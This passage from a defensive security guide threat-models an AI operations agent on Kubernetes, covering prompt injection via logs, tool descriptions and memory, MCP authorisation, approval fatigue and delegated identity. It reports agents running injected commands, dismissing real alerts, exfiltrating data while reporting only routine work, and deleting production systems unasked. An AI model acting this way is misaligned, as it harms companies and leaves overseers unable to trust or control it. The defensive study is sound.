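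Counting only exact copies of an injected command can also miss other ways the injection influences an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the injection in 72% of trials, yet in 19% it ran a dangerous command of its own. It ran none on harmless logs, so the hostile text probably affected it even when it rejected the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs (18%) as on injected ones (16%). Its results may reflect a general readiness to act, which a company should limit even without an attacker.

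An attacker may also want an agent to do nothing. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, studied language models that sort security alerts in a simulated company. The models dismissed 90% of the false alarms, but also 31% to 44% of the real attacks. They dismissed more attacks when the attacker had written a cover story into a field that outsiders could fill in. Canale then added a fixed policy that sent the most serious alerts to analysts and left the rest to Gemini 4, a current model. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it across three simulated environments, but it dismissed four attacks in three new environments. If the shop's agent sorts security alerts, a fixed rule should decide which ones it may close.

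Success rates like these depend heavily on how researchers run the test. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), correcting how the test delivered the hostile text and scored the results cut the reported rate for a small Llama model from 62.8% to zero. In the corrected test, the model read the text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it. A team that tests its own agent should check that the planted text reached the model, and should examine what the agent did as well as its summary. In the study's one successful attack on a frontier model, the agent sent data out and reported only that it had completed the ordinary task.

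### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

Filters that look for injections do poorly on logs. Pasquini and colleagues tested three detectors on their attacks. Microsoft's and Meta's missed every injection, and a research system caught 15%. Shah found that Google's filter caught none of 32 injections and Microsoft's caught one, although both recognised the same text when it stood alone. Amazon's filter didn't inspect tool results. Filters have little to detect when injected text resembles an ordinary repair note.

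AIOpsShield, a defence that Pasquini and colleagues built, removes outsiders' text without judging whether it is hostile. Before the agent is deployed, a program sends a harmless marker through every public input it can find, then searches the logs, metrics and request traces for the marker to learn which fields outsiders can fill in. A language model writes a template for each kind of record that contains such fields, which the researchers advise people to check. When the agent requests data, the defence replaces the text in those fields with placeholders such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see, for example, that one user caused fifty errors. Engineers can still access the original records.

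None of the earlier attacks worked against agents with this defence. To test whether it made an agent less capable, the researchers gave one 12 repair and diagnosis tasks three times each. It completed 18 of the 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But all 12 tasks involved either a wrong network port or a missing database user, which an engineer can diagnose without seeing what a visitor typed. The defence would probably hinder an agent more if a fault occurred only with an unusual product name or a badly formed address.

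AIOpsShield also fails if the setup misses a field or a record has no regular structure, and it doesn't cover text from a compromised tool server. The shop could use the same approach for its web logs. It would keep addresses that exactly match its own pages, since the agent needs to know which page is failing, and replace all others with placeholders. If the agent couldn't explain a fault from the cleaned records, an engineer would look at the originals.

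*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a proxy that filters what reaches the model. A separate validator examines the actions the model proposes, in case hostile text gets past the proxy.

### How tool servers widen trust

An MCP tool server often uses a single credential for all its callers, so anyone who can call the server can use that credential's permissions, at least through the tools it offers. Microsoft found remote servers that required no sign-in and ran every tool call with the server's own permissions. Strangers could use them to reach ticketing systems, personnel systems and private source code. Data from Microsoft's cloud security product suggests that 15% of remote MCP servers allow this kind of access.

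Some agent software has similar weaknesses by default. kagent, an open-source framework for running agents on Kubernetes, includes an agent that can operate the cluster, and it doesn't require users to sign in unless a company configures it to. A new installation isn't open to the internet, but if a company exposes it without adding a sign-in, a stranger could ask the agent to start privileged pods or reveal the keys for its AI models.

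The standard Kubernetes installation of Mage AI, a platform for building data pipelines, used to expose a web page to the internet without requiring a sign-in. Anyone who reached the page could run commands using a ServiceAccount with nearly full control of the cluster. Microsoft saw attackers exploit this, and Mage AI now requires a sign-in by default. Before installing such a product, a team should check whether it requires a sign-in, who can reach it over the network and which roles its ServiceAccount receives. A narrow role would limit the damage if the sign-in and network restrictions failed.

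A second problem arises when a tool server forwards a caller's token. An access token normally names the service it is for, called its audience. If a tool server accepts a token meant for a different service, someone who steals that token can use it in more places than its issuer intended. If the server also forwards the token, the next service may treat it as already checked. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says this can also make incidents harder to investigate, because the next service's logs may show a different identity from that of the tool server that sent the request, and the tool server may be unable to tell its callers apart.

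Tool descriptions can also influence an agent, because the model reads them to decide when and how to use a tool. Whoever runs the tool server can rewrite them after a company has approved the server. In an example from Podala Narasimha, a server approved months earlier changes its description to tell agents to read a secret and include it in their next call. The proposed defence is to record a hash (a short fingerprint) of the description at approval and quarantine the server if the hash changes. The company should also reject tools whose names are easily confused with those of existing tools.

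A matching fingerprint shows only that the description is the same. The server can still return hostile results or behave differently from its description. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the Model Context Protocol blog calls these labels hints. A team should base its decision on the credentials the server holds.

Even a tool that seems mundane can leak company data. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) tested injections that make an agent send information to an attacker through a logging tool. They succeeded in 63% to 100% of attempts across 18 combinations of model and MCP server. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all now several versions old. A review should check where each tool sends the text it receives, even if the tool is described as only keeping records.

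A hostile server can also influence the agent's program directly, by supplying web addresses that the program may fetch when it signs in. One of these could lead to the instance metadata service. The shop's planned block on that service would prevent this if it also covers the agent's pod. A proxy that refuses internal addresses would also protect other private services.

### What the MCP rules require

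The current MCP specification is dated 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) contain most of the rules on access, but leave several decisions to the company that runs the servers.

| Subject | MCP rule | What the company has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Signing in | Authorisation is optional | Whether any server may run without it |
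| Servers that run locally, on the same machine as the agent's program | They should take credentials from their environment | What those credentials allow and who else can read them |
| Tokens from callers | A server must accept only tokens issued for it | How to check that each server does this |
| Calls to another service | The server must not forward the caller's token and needs a separate one | Whether the separate token has the caller's permissions or broader ones |
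| Extent of access | A client should request the fewest permissions it needs | The most that any agent may receive |
| Work spanning several calls | An identifier for the work must not count as proof of identity | How to tie each identifier to one user |

The rule on calls to another service matters most for the shop. Its Kubernetes tool server could check that an engineer's token is valid and meant for it, then call the API server under its own ServiceAccount. This would comply with the specification, but the tool server would still be a confused deputy.

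Access can also grow during a task. If a client lacks a permission, the server can specify which one the operation needs. The client should then request a new token that covers both its earlier permissions and the new one. This avoids granting everything at the start, but an agent could hold a broad token after a long investigation. The service that issues the tokens should therefore set a fixed limit on the permissions each agent can receive.

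A tool server that connects users to an outside service may use one identity there for all its clients. If a user has already approved that identity, the outside service may not ask for consent again, even when the request comes from an attacker's client. MCP requires the tool server to ask the user for consent separately for each client.

An agent's program may also deal with a dozen tool servers, each with a different token issuer. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* explains that an attacker can exploit this by getting the program to attribute a response to the wrong issuer. The July rules require the program to record which issuer it expects and compare it with the one named in the response. However, issuers aren't yet required to name themselves, and the program may skip the check if an issuer neither names itself nor advertises that it will. The shop should choose issuers that name themselves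 in their responses.

### Memory and messages between agents

Injected text that an agent saves to memory can outlast the log it came from. For example, an outsider might plant a false cause for an incident in a log, and the agent might save it in a note. By the time a later session relies on that note, the company may have deleted the log, so an engineer can't easily tell where the false cause came from.

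Podala Narasimha recommends recording the user, tool and session behind every saved memory, along with a level of trust. Text derived from untrusted tool results should be reviewed before it enters long-term memory. Agents and customers should have separate memories, and the company should be able to restore an earlier version after an attack. The labels have to stay attached when memories are summarised, because a model can turn a suspicious log line into a sensible-looking lesson. The drawback is that somebody has to review the notes, and an agent with few approved notes learns less from past incidents.

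Keeping the full text of every long run is expensive. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests storing identifiers, hashes and labels instead, with pointers to the content. An investigator could use these to trace a memory to its source, provided the company keeps the content long enough.

Text can also gain authority when one agent hands it to another, as *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows. Authenticating the sender protects against an impostor, but a genuine agent can pass on hostile text it has read. Messages should therefore also carry labels showing the text's original source. The shop has only one agent today, but it would need these labels if it divided the agent's work among several.

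### Separating the reader from the planner

An agent can use one component to read untrusted data and another to decide what to do. CaMeL, a research design that Podala Narasimha adapts for Kubernetes, separates these roles into a quarantined reader and a privileged planner. The interpreter that carries out the plan tracks what each piece of data may be used for, so text from outside can supply a value, such as a date or a file name, but can't add a step to the plan.

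In the Kubernetes version, the two components run in separate pods with separate identities. The reader has read-only tools and no access to outside addresses. The planner receives only the reader's structured summary, never the raw logs. The separation is weaker if that summary is prose, because an attacker who controls the reader can write new instructions into it. In the shop, the reader should return only the program's name, a fault chosen from a fixed list, the number of errors and the time they began.

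For the afternoon's checkout fault, the reader would report that the checkout program had run out of memory and when this began. The planner would check the database's load and propose a higher memory limit, as before. The reader could not pass on the log line that told the agent to shut down the checkout, because its report would have no field for it.

A false diagnosis is harder to stop. CaMeL's separation works best when the planner can choose its steps before seeing the data, but an operations agent has to choose them based on what it finds. If "incompatible database version" is on the list of faults, an outsider who plants evidence for it might still get the planner to propose a downgrade. Pasquini and colleagues write that defences based on policies or expected behaviour don't transfer easily to open-ended work such as incident response.

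The shop can reduce this risk by leaving version changes off the planner's list of repairs. It can also require the planner to check the reader's report against evidence that visitors can't write, such as the record Kubernetes makes when it stops a program for exceeding its memory limit. An attacker might still cause a needless restart or a larger cloud bill.

Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how many attacks this separation stops or how many tasks it prevents an agent from finishing. At the shop, an engineer would have to handle any fault that isn't on the list. The team could estimate how often this would happen by replaying last year's incidents and counting those the fixed fields couldn't describe. Dividing a diagnosis into stages can also help engineers recover from failures. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system with four logged stages in which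 engineers could find the stage that failed and rerun the work from there.

### Keeping three properties apart

A simpler rule limits what a single session may combine. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the idea behind it, and Meta turned it into a guideline called the Agents Rule of Two. Podala Narasimha summarises the three properties as follows:

- The session receives untrusted input.
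- The session can access sensitive data or take privileged actions.
- The session can communicate with the outside or change something.

Serious harm usually requires all three, so a session should have at most two unless a person approves. The shop's agent currently has all three because it reads visitors' text, its tool servers can open customer data, and it can edit programs.

The agent must read logs to do its job, so the shop can't remove untrusted input from an investigation. It could instead split the work between two kinds of session. An investigating session would read logs and load figures, then report to an engineer, but would have no tools for changing anything or sending data outside. A repairing session could edit programs and propose configuration changes, but would never read logs, tickets or earlier notes. To confirm that a repair worked, it would read the pods' status and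 error counts, which contain no text from visitors. Neither kind of session could open the customer-data bucket.

The investigation and repair sessions need separate credentials, because telling an agent not to use a tool doesn't remove its permission to use it. They also need separate contexts, because if the agent's program copied the investigation's conversation into the repair session, it would copy any injected text too. An engineer should start the repair by choosing the program and the type of change from a form.

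This would nearly complete the smaller of the two cuts in the shop's attack graph, because the sessions that can act would no longer read logs. The team would still have to revoke the leftover administrator token.

Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of this rule's protection or drawbacks either. The clearest drawback is delay, since an engineer has to be awake to connect the two sessions. If the shop wants some repairs to happen overnight, it could let a fixed program start them when trusted measurements meet set conditions, and limit how often it does so.

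The rule also depends on recognising every route by which data can leave. The agent has to contact its model, so anything in its context reaches the model's provider. *Log-To-Leak* shows that a tool that appears internal, such as a logging tool, can also send data elsewhere. Logs may contain customers' details, so the shop should remove those details before the investigating session reads the logs.

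Outsiders can still influence the engineer who reads the agent's report. Pasquini and colleagues saw agents add accurate, nonpublic details, such as the web server's exact version, to a false diagnosis that an attacker had planted. These details made the attacker's proposed fix look like the result of careful work.

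## Paths through people, from requests to approvals and borrowed sessions

An engineer who believes a diagnosis planted by an attacker might act on it with their own permissions, which limits on the agent don't restrict. The shop's attack graph omits this path because it contains only components. The graph should also include people, in four roles. Requesters ask the agent for work, developers lend agents their credentials, approvers agree to changes, and administrators decide what everyone may do. One person can hold several roles, so the shop should also stop its six approvers from approving their own requests.

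### Requesters

Each of the forty engineers needs an arrow to the agent, because the agent acts on their requests. An engineer can use the agent to reach everything it can reach, including customer data. Customers need a similar but weaker arrow if their complaints enter the agent's ticket queue.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a precise condition for the confused deputy problem. They describe permissions as a set R of pairs, where (x, y) is in R if x has permission to access or influence y. When an agent accesses a target, it acts as a confused deputy if

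(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

The user here is the signed-in person who started the task. In the framework's example, an employee who can't open the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to answer.

Suppose only four of the shop's engineers may open the customer-data bucket themselves, and one of the other 36 asks the agent for a customer's recent orders. The pair (engineer, bucket) is not in R. Neither is (agent, bucket), because the agent's own cloud role can only call the model, and the permission to open the bucket belongs to the cloud tool server. A literal check would therefore find no problem. To catch this case, the shop should count the tool servers' permissions as the agent's. It should count only the permissions the engineer has without the agent. Otherwise, being able to ask the agent would count as access to the bucket,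 and the condition could never hold.

With these two adjustments, the condition holds for all 36 engineers. The team can run the same comparison for every engineer and every resource the tool servers can reach. Some matches will be intentional. For example, the shop may want an engineer who can't restart the checkout directly to do so through the agent, which is part of the reason for having one. The team should list these exceptions and remove the other matches.

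Checks for prompt injection may miss a confused deputy. In the framework, an indirect injection involves an instruction from an unauthenticated source and an action that doesn't serve the user's task. Neither applies when the engineer asks for the orders, because the engineer has signed in and the task requires reading them.

The condition also covers only direct access. If one of the four permitted engineers asks about an order and the agent saves the answer to its memory, a colleague might get it later without the agent opening the bucket again. Siu and colleagues treat leaks between users as a separate failure, which they call a violation of data isolation. Delegated authority would be the lasting fix for the requests themselves, but it is quicker to remove the tool server role's access to the bucket, which the attack graph already requires.

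### Developers and their sessions

The operations agent is probably not the only agent with access to the shop's cluster, since developers also run coding agents on their laptops. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 38% of them worked on projects involving production systems.

A coding agent usually runs under the developer's account on their laptop. Unless it is isolated, it can read the same files as the developer, which may include a Git token, an active cloud session and the configuration file that gives access to a cluster. If the agent uses that file, the cluster's API server authenticates it as the developer and logs its requests under the developer's name.

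Suppose one of the shop's developers is allowed to edit programs in the shop's namespace and stays signed in to the cluster all day. The developer's coding agent reads an outside software package's documentation, which contains a prompt injection. Using the developer's session, the agent could then edit a program to load the leftover administrator token. This would give the attacker administrator access to the cluster from the developer's laptop, without involving the operations agent, its tool servers or an approver.

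An article from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, traces the longer route that software takes from the laptop through source control, the build pipeline, the image registry and the deployment system to a running pod. An agent may gain stronger credentials along this route, because build pipelines often hold cloud keys and the keys that sign software. The article recommends that agents never borrow a developer's personal credentials, and suggests running highly autonomous agents in disposable virtual machines that don't contain the laptop's credential files.

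In mid-2025, attackers broke into a cryptocurrency exchange using a developer's cloud session. No AI agent took part, but the intrusion shows how much damage a borrowed session can do. Palo Alto Networks connects it to Slow Pisces, a North Korean group. The attackers used a targeted phishing message to gain lasting access to the developer's workstation, where the session was already active, and went from that session to a deployment system's token. With the token, they read secrets, worked across namespaces and left a backdoor in a production pod. They then moved into the exchange's cloud systems and stole millions in cryptocurrency. Giving developers production access only on request and for a short time would have made the session much less useful to the attackers.

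The same group had used session tokens before. In February 2025, it took AWS session tokens from a developer at one of Bybit's suppliers and stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange. Palo Alto Networks also suspects it of stealing an employee's session tokens at BitoPro, a Taiwanese exchange, and making fraudulent transfers during a maintenance window, when the transfers looked like routine work. Session tokens expire, but these stayed valid long enough for the thefts.

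Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who went from a developer's local environment to full cloud administration in less than 72 hours. They used language models to automate credential theft and exploited the cloud's trust in a build system. A coding agent that can read a developer's files starts with much the same access. Misuse of that access can therefore have serious consequences, but these attacks don't indicate how often a company's own agent would misuse it.

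### How carefully people approve

Two of the shop's paths to cluster administration normally need a person's approval, and the attack graph assumed that this person always approves. The available studies suggest that this assumption is close to what people do, though they mostly cover coding agents and personal assistants.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts; an earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5%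 after 50 or more prompts.

An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own systems. An on-call engineer might check a command more carefully if it could take down a live service. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

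An independent experiment also found that people approve much of what they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. Some of the extra actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but 35% of these participants let the assistant read recent bank transactions.

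Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but the group approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Reducing prompts may therefore not be enough to make people more careful, but a "never" rule blocks an action without relying on their attention.

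Surveys suggest that software developers have similar habits. Wu and colleagues found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. Warning approvers about past incidents may therefore do little on its own.

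In a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. People may overstate their own care, so the real figures could be worse. Almost all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. That preference is risky for an operations agent, since the intruders at Hugging Face obtained nearly all the credentials they used there through reads.

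### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose the shop's agent asks for approval 200 times a day. At 30 seconds each, the approvals take 100 minutes. If the six approvers share them equally, each spends about 17 minutes a day. But if one person handles all 200 in an eight-hour shift, a request arrives every 2.4 minutes on average, and the interruptions may be a bigger burden than the 100 minutes of approving.

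Reviewing 200 requests at thirty seconds each takes 100 minutes. An approver who takes eight seconds per request, like the participants in Yan's experiment, finishes in 27 minutes, so the temptation to rush is strong. Even thirty seconds is too short to check a complicated change properly. If each request needed five minutes, all 200 would take nearly 17 hours.

Some users respond by turning the approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act automatically. In 31, including some of those 80, users had approved a prompt that showed a command without making clear what it would do to their files. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine even though the script may contain any code.

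### What an approval should show and cover

Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show old and new versions side by side, were less likely to approve infrastructure changes without close review. This is only a correlation, since careful people may simply inspect more diffs, but a diff does give the approver something concrete to check. Salerno and colleagues recommend making an action's consequences clear, including whether anyone can undo it. For the shop, an approval request should include:

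- the cluster, namespace and object that will change, with the old and new values
- the expected effect, and how to reverse it
- the person who asked, and the credential that will make the change
- whether the agent read text from outsiders before proposing it.

The tool server should generate the factual part of the approval prompt from the request it will carry out. If the model wrote it, an attacker who controlled the model could describe a deletion as routine cleanup. The agent's explanation can still appear, as long as the approver can tell which text came from the model.

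Each approval should cover one exact action. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described approving a request expecting one action, but the agent did another. To prevent this, the system can store a hash of the tool's name, its arguments and the current version of the object. If any of these changes, the approval no longer applies. If the action runs a script, the hash must also cover the script's contents. An approval to raise the checkout program's memory limit from 512 megabytes to one gigabyte would then not allow the agent to raise it to 64 gigabytes or edit another program.

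The approval should also work only once and expire soon, perhaps after ten minutes. A restart that makes sense during an outage might cause another outage that evening. For the same reason, the shop shouldn't offer a "don't ask again" button for production changes. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may have approved out of fatigue.

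Refusals need a clear scope as well. If an approver refuses to let the agent delete the checkout program, the agent might propose scaling it to zero, which would have much the same effect. The approver should be able to reject either that one action or the whole approach. The tool server, or another component the agent can't bypass, has to enforce approvals and refusals.

### Administrators

The attack graph left out human administrators to show what everyone else could reach. But administrators control the role bindings, so they can add arrows to the graph by mistake. The CNCF article describes a familiar case where somebody "temporarily" gives an agent full cluster administration to investigate an alert. If nobody removes the binding, an attacker who takes over the agent months later gets the same access.

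Broad roles are tempting because they already exist and rarely fail for lack of a permission. In one case inside Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a cloud role with full control of the account. The automated classifier detected the mismatch. A hurried administrator or an agent with permission to assign roles could make the same choice, which is a good reason not to give the shop's agent that permission.

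Even a carefully written role can grant more than its author intends. For an agent that only restarts programs, the CNCF article proposes permission to get, list and patch Deployments in a single namespace. A Deployment is the object that keeps a set number of copies of a program running. The role blocks direct reads of secrets but, contrary to the article's claim, an attacker who controlled the agent could still reach them by patching a Deployment to change what a program loads, as with the shop's Kubernetes tool server. The shop would need an admission policy that restricts the agent's patches to the change that triggers a restart.

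Temporary bindings should expire automatically, and a second administrator should review every change to a role. The review is more useful if it covers how the change affects the attack graph. A reviewer may miss one new verb in a long role definition, but would probably notice that the agent could now reach every secret in the cluster.

### Damage done with valid permissions

Two reported cases involved agents that used valid credentials, with no attacker present.

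In December 2025, a 13-hour AWS outage affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* relays the Financial Times' account, based on four unnamed sources. According to that account, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon gave Kiro the same permissions as its operator, and nobody else had to approve the change, although a second approval was normal practice.

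Amazon blamed the outage on misconfigured access controls and said it could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. Amazon also denied the newspaper's report of a second outage that affected AWS. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, the company neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

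Both accounts agree that the engineer's access was enough to cause the outage, which is the most important point for a threat model. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done equal damage. But if the Financial Times' account is correct, the agent chose the deletion, so the engineer's judgment no longer limited how the role was used. Amazon hasn't published the role's exact scope.

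The other case involved PocketOS, a company that kept its production database on a hosting platform called Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. An agent working on an unrelated problem found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine and, without being asked, used it to delete the storage that held the database. The token gave access to everything in the account, across all its workspaces. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab admits that Railway's interface didn't make the right choice obvious.

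People who deleted storage through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. The agent used an older API that deleted the storage immediately and made the backups appear to be gone too. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to that API.

| | AWS and Kiro | PocketOS and Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Whose credential | An engineer's role | The customer's account token, which the agent found on the user's machine |
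| Scope | Broader than expected, and enough to disrupt a production service | Everything in the account |
| Human check | No second approval, according to the Financial Times' sources | None on the interface the agent used |
| What narrower access would have changed | A role without production access would have prevented the outage | A token limited to a non-production environment could not have deleted the database |
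| Change afterwards | Mandatory peer review for production access | A 48-hour delay before deletion |

A token limited to one project might not have protected PocketOS if that project included the production environment. The token would have had to exclude that environment too.

### Approval or narrower permissions

Narrow permissions work at any hour and don't depend on anyone reading approval requests carefully. But somebody has to predict what the agent will need, and if it lacks a permission during an outage, engineers may have to do the repair by hand. If this happens often, an administrator will probably widen the agent's role.

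Approvals can settle questions that a role can't express, such as whether a permitted restart is wise at that moment. People also seem to engage more when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans before answering, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because they may reject a plan only because they wanted different work.

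Neither control on the agent would reliably prevent damage when a person acts on its advice. Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, according to Amazon, one of them involved AI tools and was caused by an engineer following inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. An agent with no write access could have given the same advice. Limits on the engineer's own production access, or a reviewer who checked the advice independently, might have helped.

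The evidence supports using narrower permissions as the main defence and keeping approvals for the few decisions that need judgement. When measured, people catch too few bad requests for a company to rely on approvals to contain a broad credential. Delays like Railway's are also valuable because they give people time to undo a mistake that both controls missed.

Suppose the shop's 200 daily requests consist of 150 reads, 40 restarts and 10 lasting configuration changes. Once the tool servers' roles exclude secrets and customer data, the reads can go ahead without approval. The restarts can too, if a fixed rule limits each program to three an hour. Only the ten configuration changes then need approval. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes 50 minutes, which is half the original total but ten times as long per request.

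## Choosing whose authority the agent uses and where each action is checked

Suppose Dana, one of the shop's forty engineers, asks the agent to free some memory on the cluster. The agent misjudges which program matters least, or follows instructions planted in a log, and tries to scale the checkout program from three copies to zero. If the call succeeds, customers can't pay. Whether it succeeds depends on whose permissions the agent uses and how much of the call each check examines.

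### Three designs

An agent can act as itself, act as the user, or act only where both have permission. If A is the set of actions the agent and its tool servers may take, and U is the set the user may take, these designs allow A, U and A ∩ U respectively. In the table, A includes scaling the checkout.

| Who starts the work | Agent acts as itself | Agent acts as the user | Both need permission |
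|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, who may scale the checkout | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lee, an engineer who may not | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| A cluster administrator | Limited to A | Everything the administrator can do | Limited to A |
| An alert, with no user present | Works | No user to act as | No user to check |

The shop's agent currently acts as itself, which makes it a confused deputy for Lee. Acting as the user fixes that, but then any instructions injected while the agent is working for an administrator run with the administrator's permissions. Requiring both the agent and the user to have permission for each action avoids both problems.

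NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people commonly share their own credentials with agents, which makes it hard to establish who did what. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the user or system that operates it. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the security agencies' joint guidance also calls for a distinct identity for each agent.

Requiring both permissions would block intended exceptions, such as engineers who may restart the checkout only through the agent. If Lee is one of them, the shop could give Lee a separate permission to request restarts. The gateway would check that permission, and the restart would run under the agent's identity. Each exception deliberately creates a confused deputy, because it lets someone use the agent's authority to do what they can't do directly, so the list should be short.

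### Token exchange

OAuth is a standard that lets a program obtain limited access to a service without the user's password. An authorisation server issues the program a token, which the service then checks. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, explain how to apply OAuth and related standards to agents. One of these, token exchange, lets a program trade one token for another with a different audience or fewer permissions. Podala Narasimha has the gateway make the trade. With a gateway, Dana's request would go as follows:

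1. Dana signs in, and the agent's program receives a token that names her.
2. The program sends the scaling call to the gateway with Dana's token and proof of its own identity.
3. The gateway exchanges Dana's token for one that names Dana as the subject and the agent as the actor. The new token works only at the Kubernetes tool server.
4. The tool server checks that both Dana and the agent may scale the checkout.
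5. The tool server calls the API server with its own ServiceAccount token.

The exchange puts two names in a token but doesn't make the tool server check both. If the tool server's code ignores Dana's name, the agent is acting as itself again. The API server can't correct this mistake, because the request in step 5 doesn't include Dana's name.

Kasselman and colleagues also describe transaction tokens, which services can use among themselves while handling a request. Each token is valid for one transaction with fixed details, so a token for scaling the checkout to two copies could not be used to scale it to zero.

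### SPIFFE identities

In step 2, the agent's program needs a way to prove its identity. SPIFFE is a standard for giving each program a name within a company's systems and a credential to prove it. When the agent's pod starts, the issuing software checks evidence that may include the pod's namespace and ServiceAccount, then gives the pod a short-lived certificate with a private key.

When the program sends the scaling call, it and the gateway present their certificates to each other. The gateway can then tell that the call came from the on-call agent and not from another workload, such as the public web pod. The gateway and the tool server identify each other in the same way. The certificates don't identify Dana or specify the number of copies, so the shop would still need token exchange to pass on her identity. They also remain valid if injected text controls the model.

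A proxy between two programs can break this arrangement, because the receiving program may get only the proxy's certificate. Kasselman and colleagues suggest signing individual messages then. ServiceAccount tokens limited to a named audience may be enough for one agent in one cluster. Podala Narasimha recommends SPIFFE for identities that span several clusters or services outside Kubernetes.

### Kubernetes impersonation

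Impersonation lets the API server apply Dana's permissions itself. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* describes the process, which for the scaling call would be:

1. The tool server sends the request with its own token and a header naming Dana.
2. The API server authenticates the tool server and checks that it may impersonate Dana.
3. The API server replaces the tool server's identity in the request with Dana's.
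4. The API server checks whether Dana may scale the checkout, and its audit log records both identities.

If the header named Lee, the request would fail at step 4.

The original impersonation permission lets the tool server do everything that Dana may do. Constrained impersonation, described in Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025), splits this permission in two. The tool server needs one permission to impersonate Dana and another to take a particular kind of action while impersonating someone. Dana must also have permission for the action, but the tool server doesn't need that permission itself. The API server therefore allows only the actions in A ∩ U, where A is the set of actions the tool server may take for others and U is the set Dana may take.

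Constrained impersonation first appeared as an alpha feature in Kubernetes 1.35. It has been in beta and on by default since 1.36, and the developers plan a stable release in 1.38. Four details affect how safely a team can use it:

- If the new checks fail, the API server falls back to the old permission, so the team must delete any old grants.
- Permissions combine across users. If the tool server may impersonate Dana and Lee, and may read pods and scale programs for others, it can attempt both actions as either of them.
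- If Dana's access comes from a group, the tool server must name that group in the request and needs permission to do so. It should never have permission to name "system:masters", whose members bypass RBAC.
- Later checks receive Dana's identity, so an admission policy that applies only to the agent's account will miss the request.

The API server also gets no proof that Dana asked for anything. An intruder with the tool server's token could name whichever engineer has the permission the intruder needs. If the tool server may impersonate all forty engineers, the intruder can reach A ∩ (U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ U₄₀). Impersonation stops Lee from exceeding his permissions, but limiting the damage from a stolen token depends on keeping A small.

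### Work that starts without a user

When an alert triggers the agent overnight, it has no user to act for. Reusing a user's earlier token would attribute the agent's work to that user and leave the user's permissions exposed overnight. Kasselman and colleagues describe an OAuth process in which the agent proves its identity with a short-lived credential and obtains a token under its own identity.

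Having the agent act as itself therefore suits unattended work, but A is then the only limit on its permissions. The shop should use a separate identity for this work, with fewer permissions than the agent has when an engineer is present. At night, the agent could read pods' status and error counts, and restart the checkout up to three times an hour. Only the program that receives alerts should be able to start a session under this identity.

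A task that Dana schedules to run every night is also unattended. It should have its own identity with narrow permissions, and list Dana as its owner, so that it doesn't depend on her account after she changes jobs.

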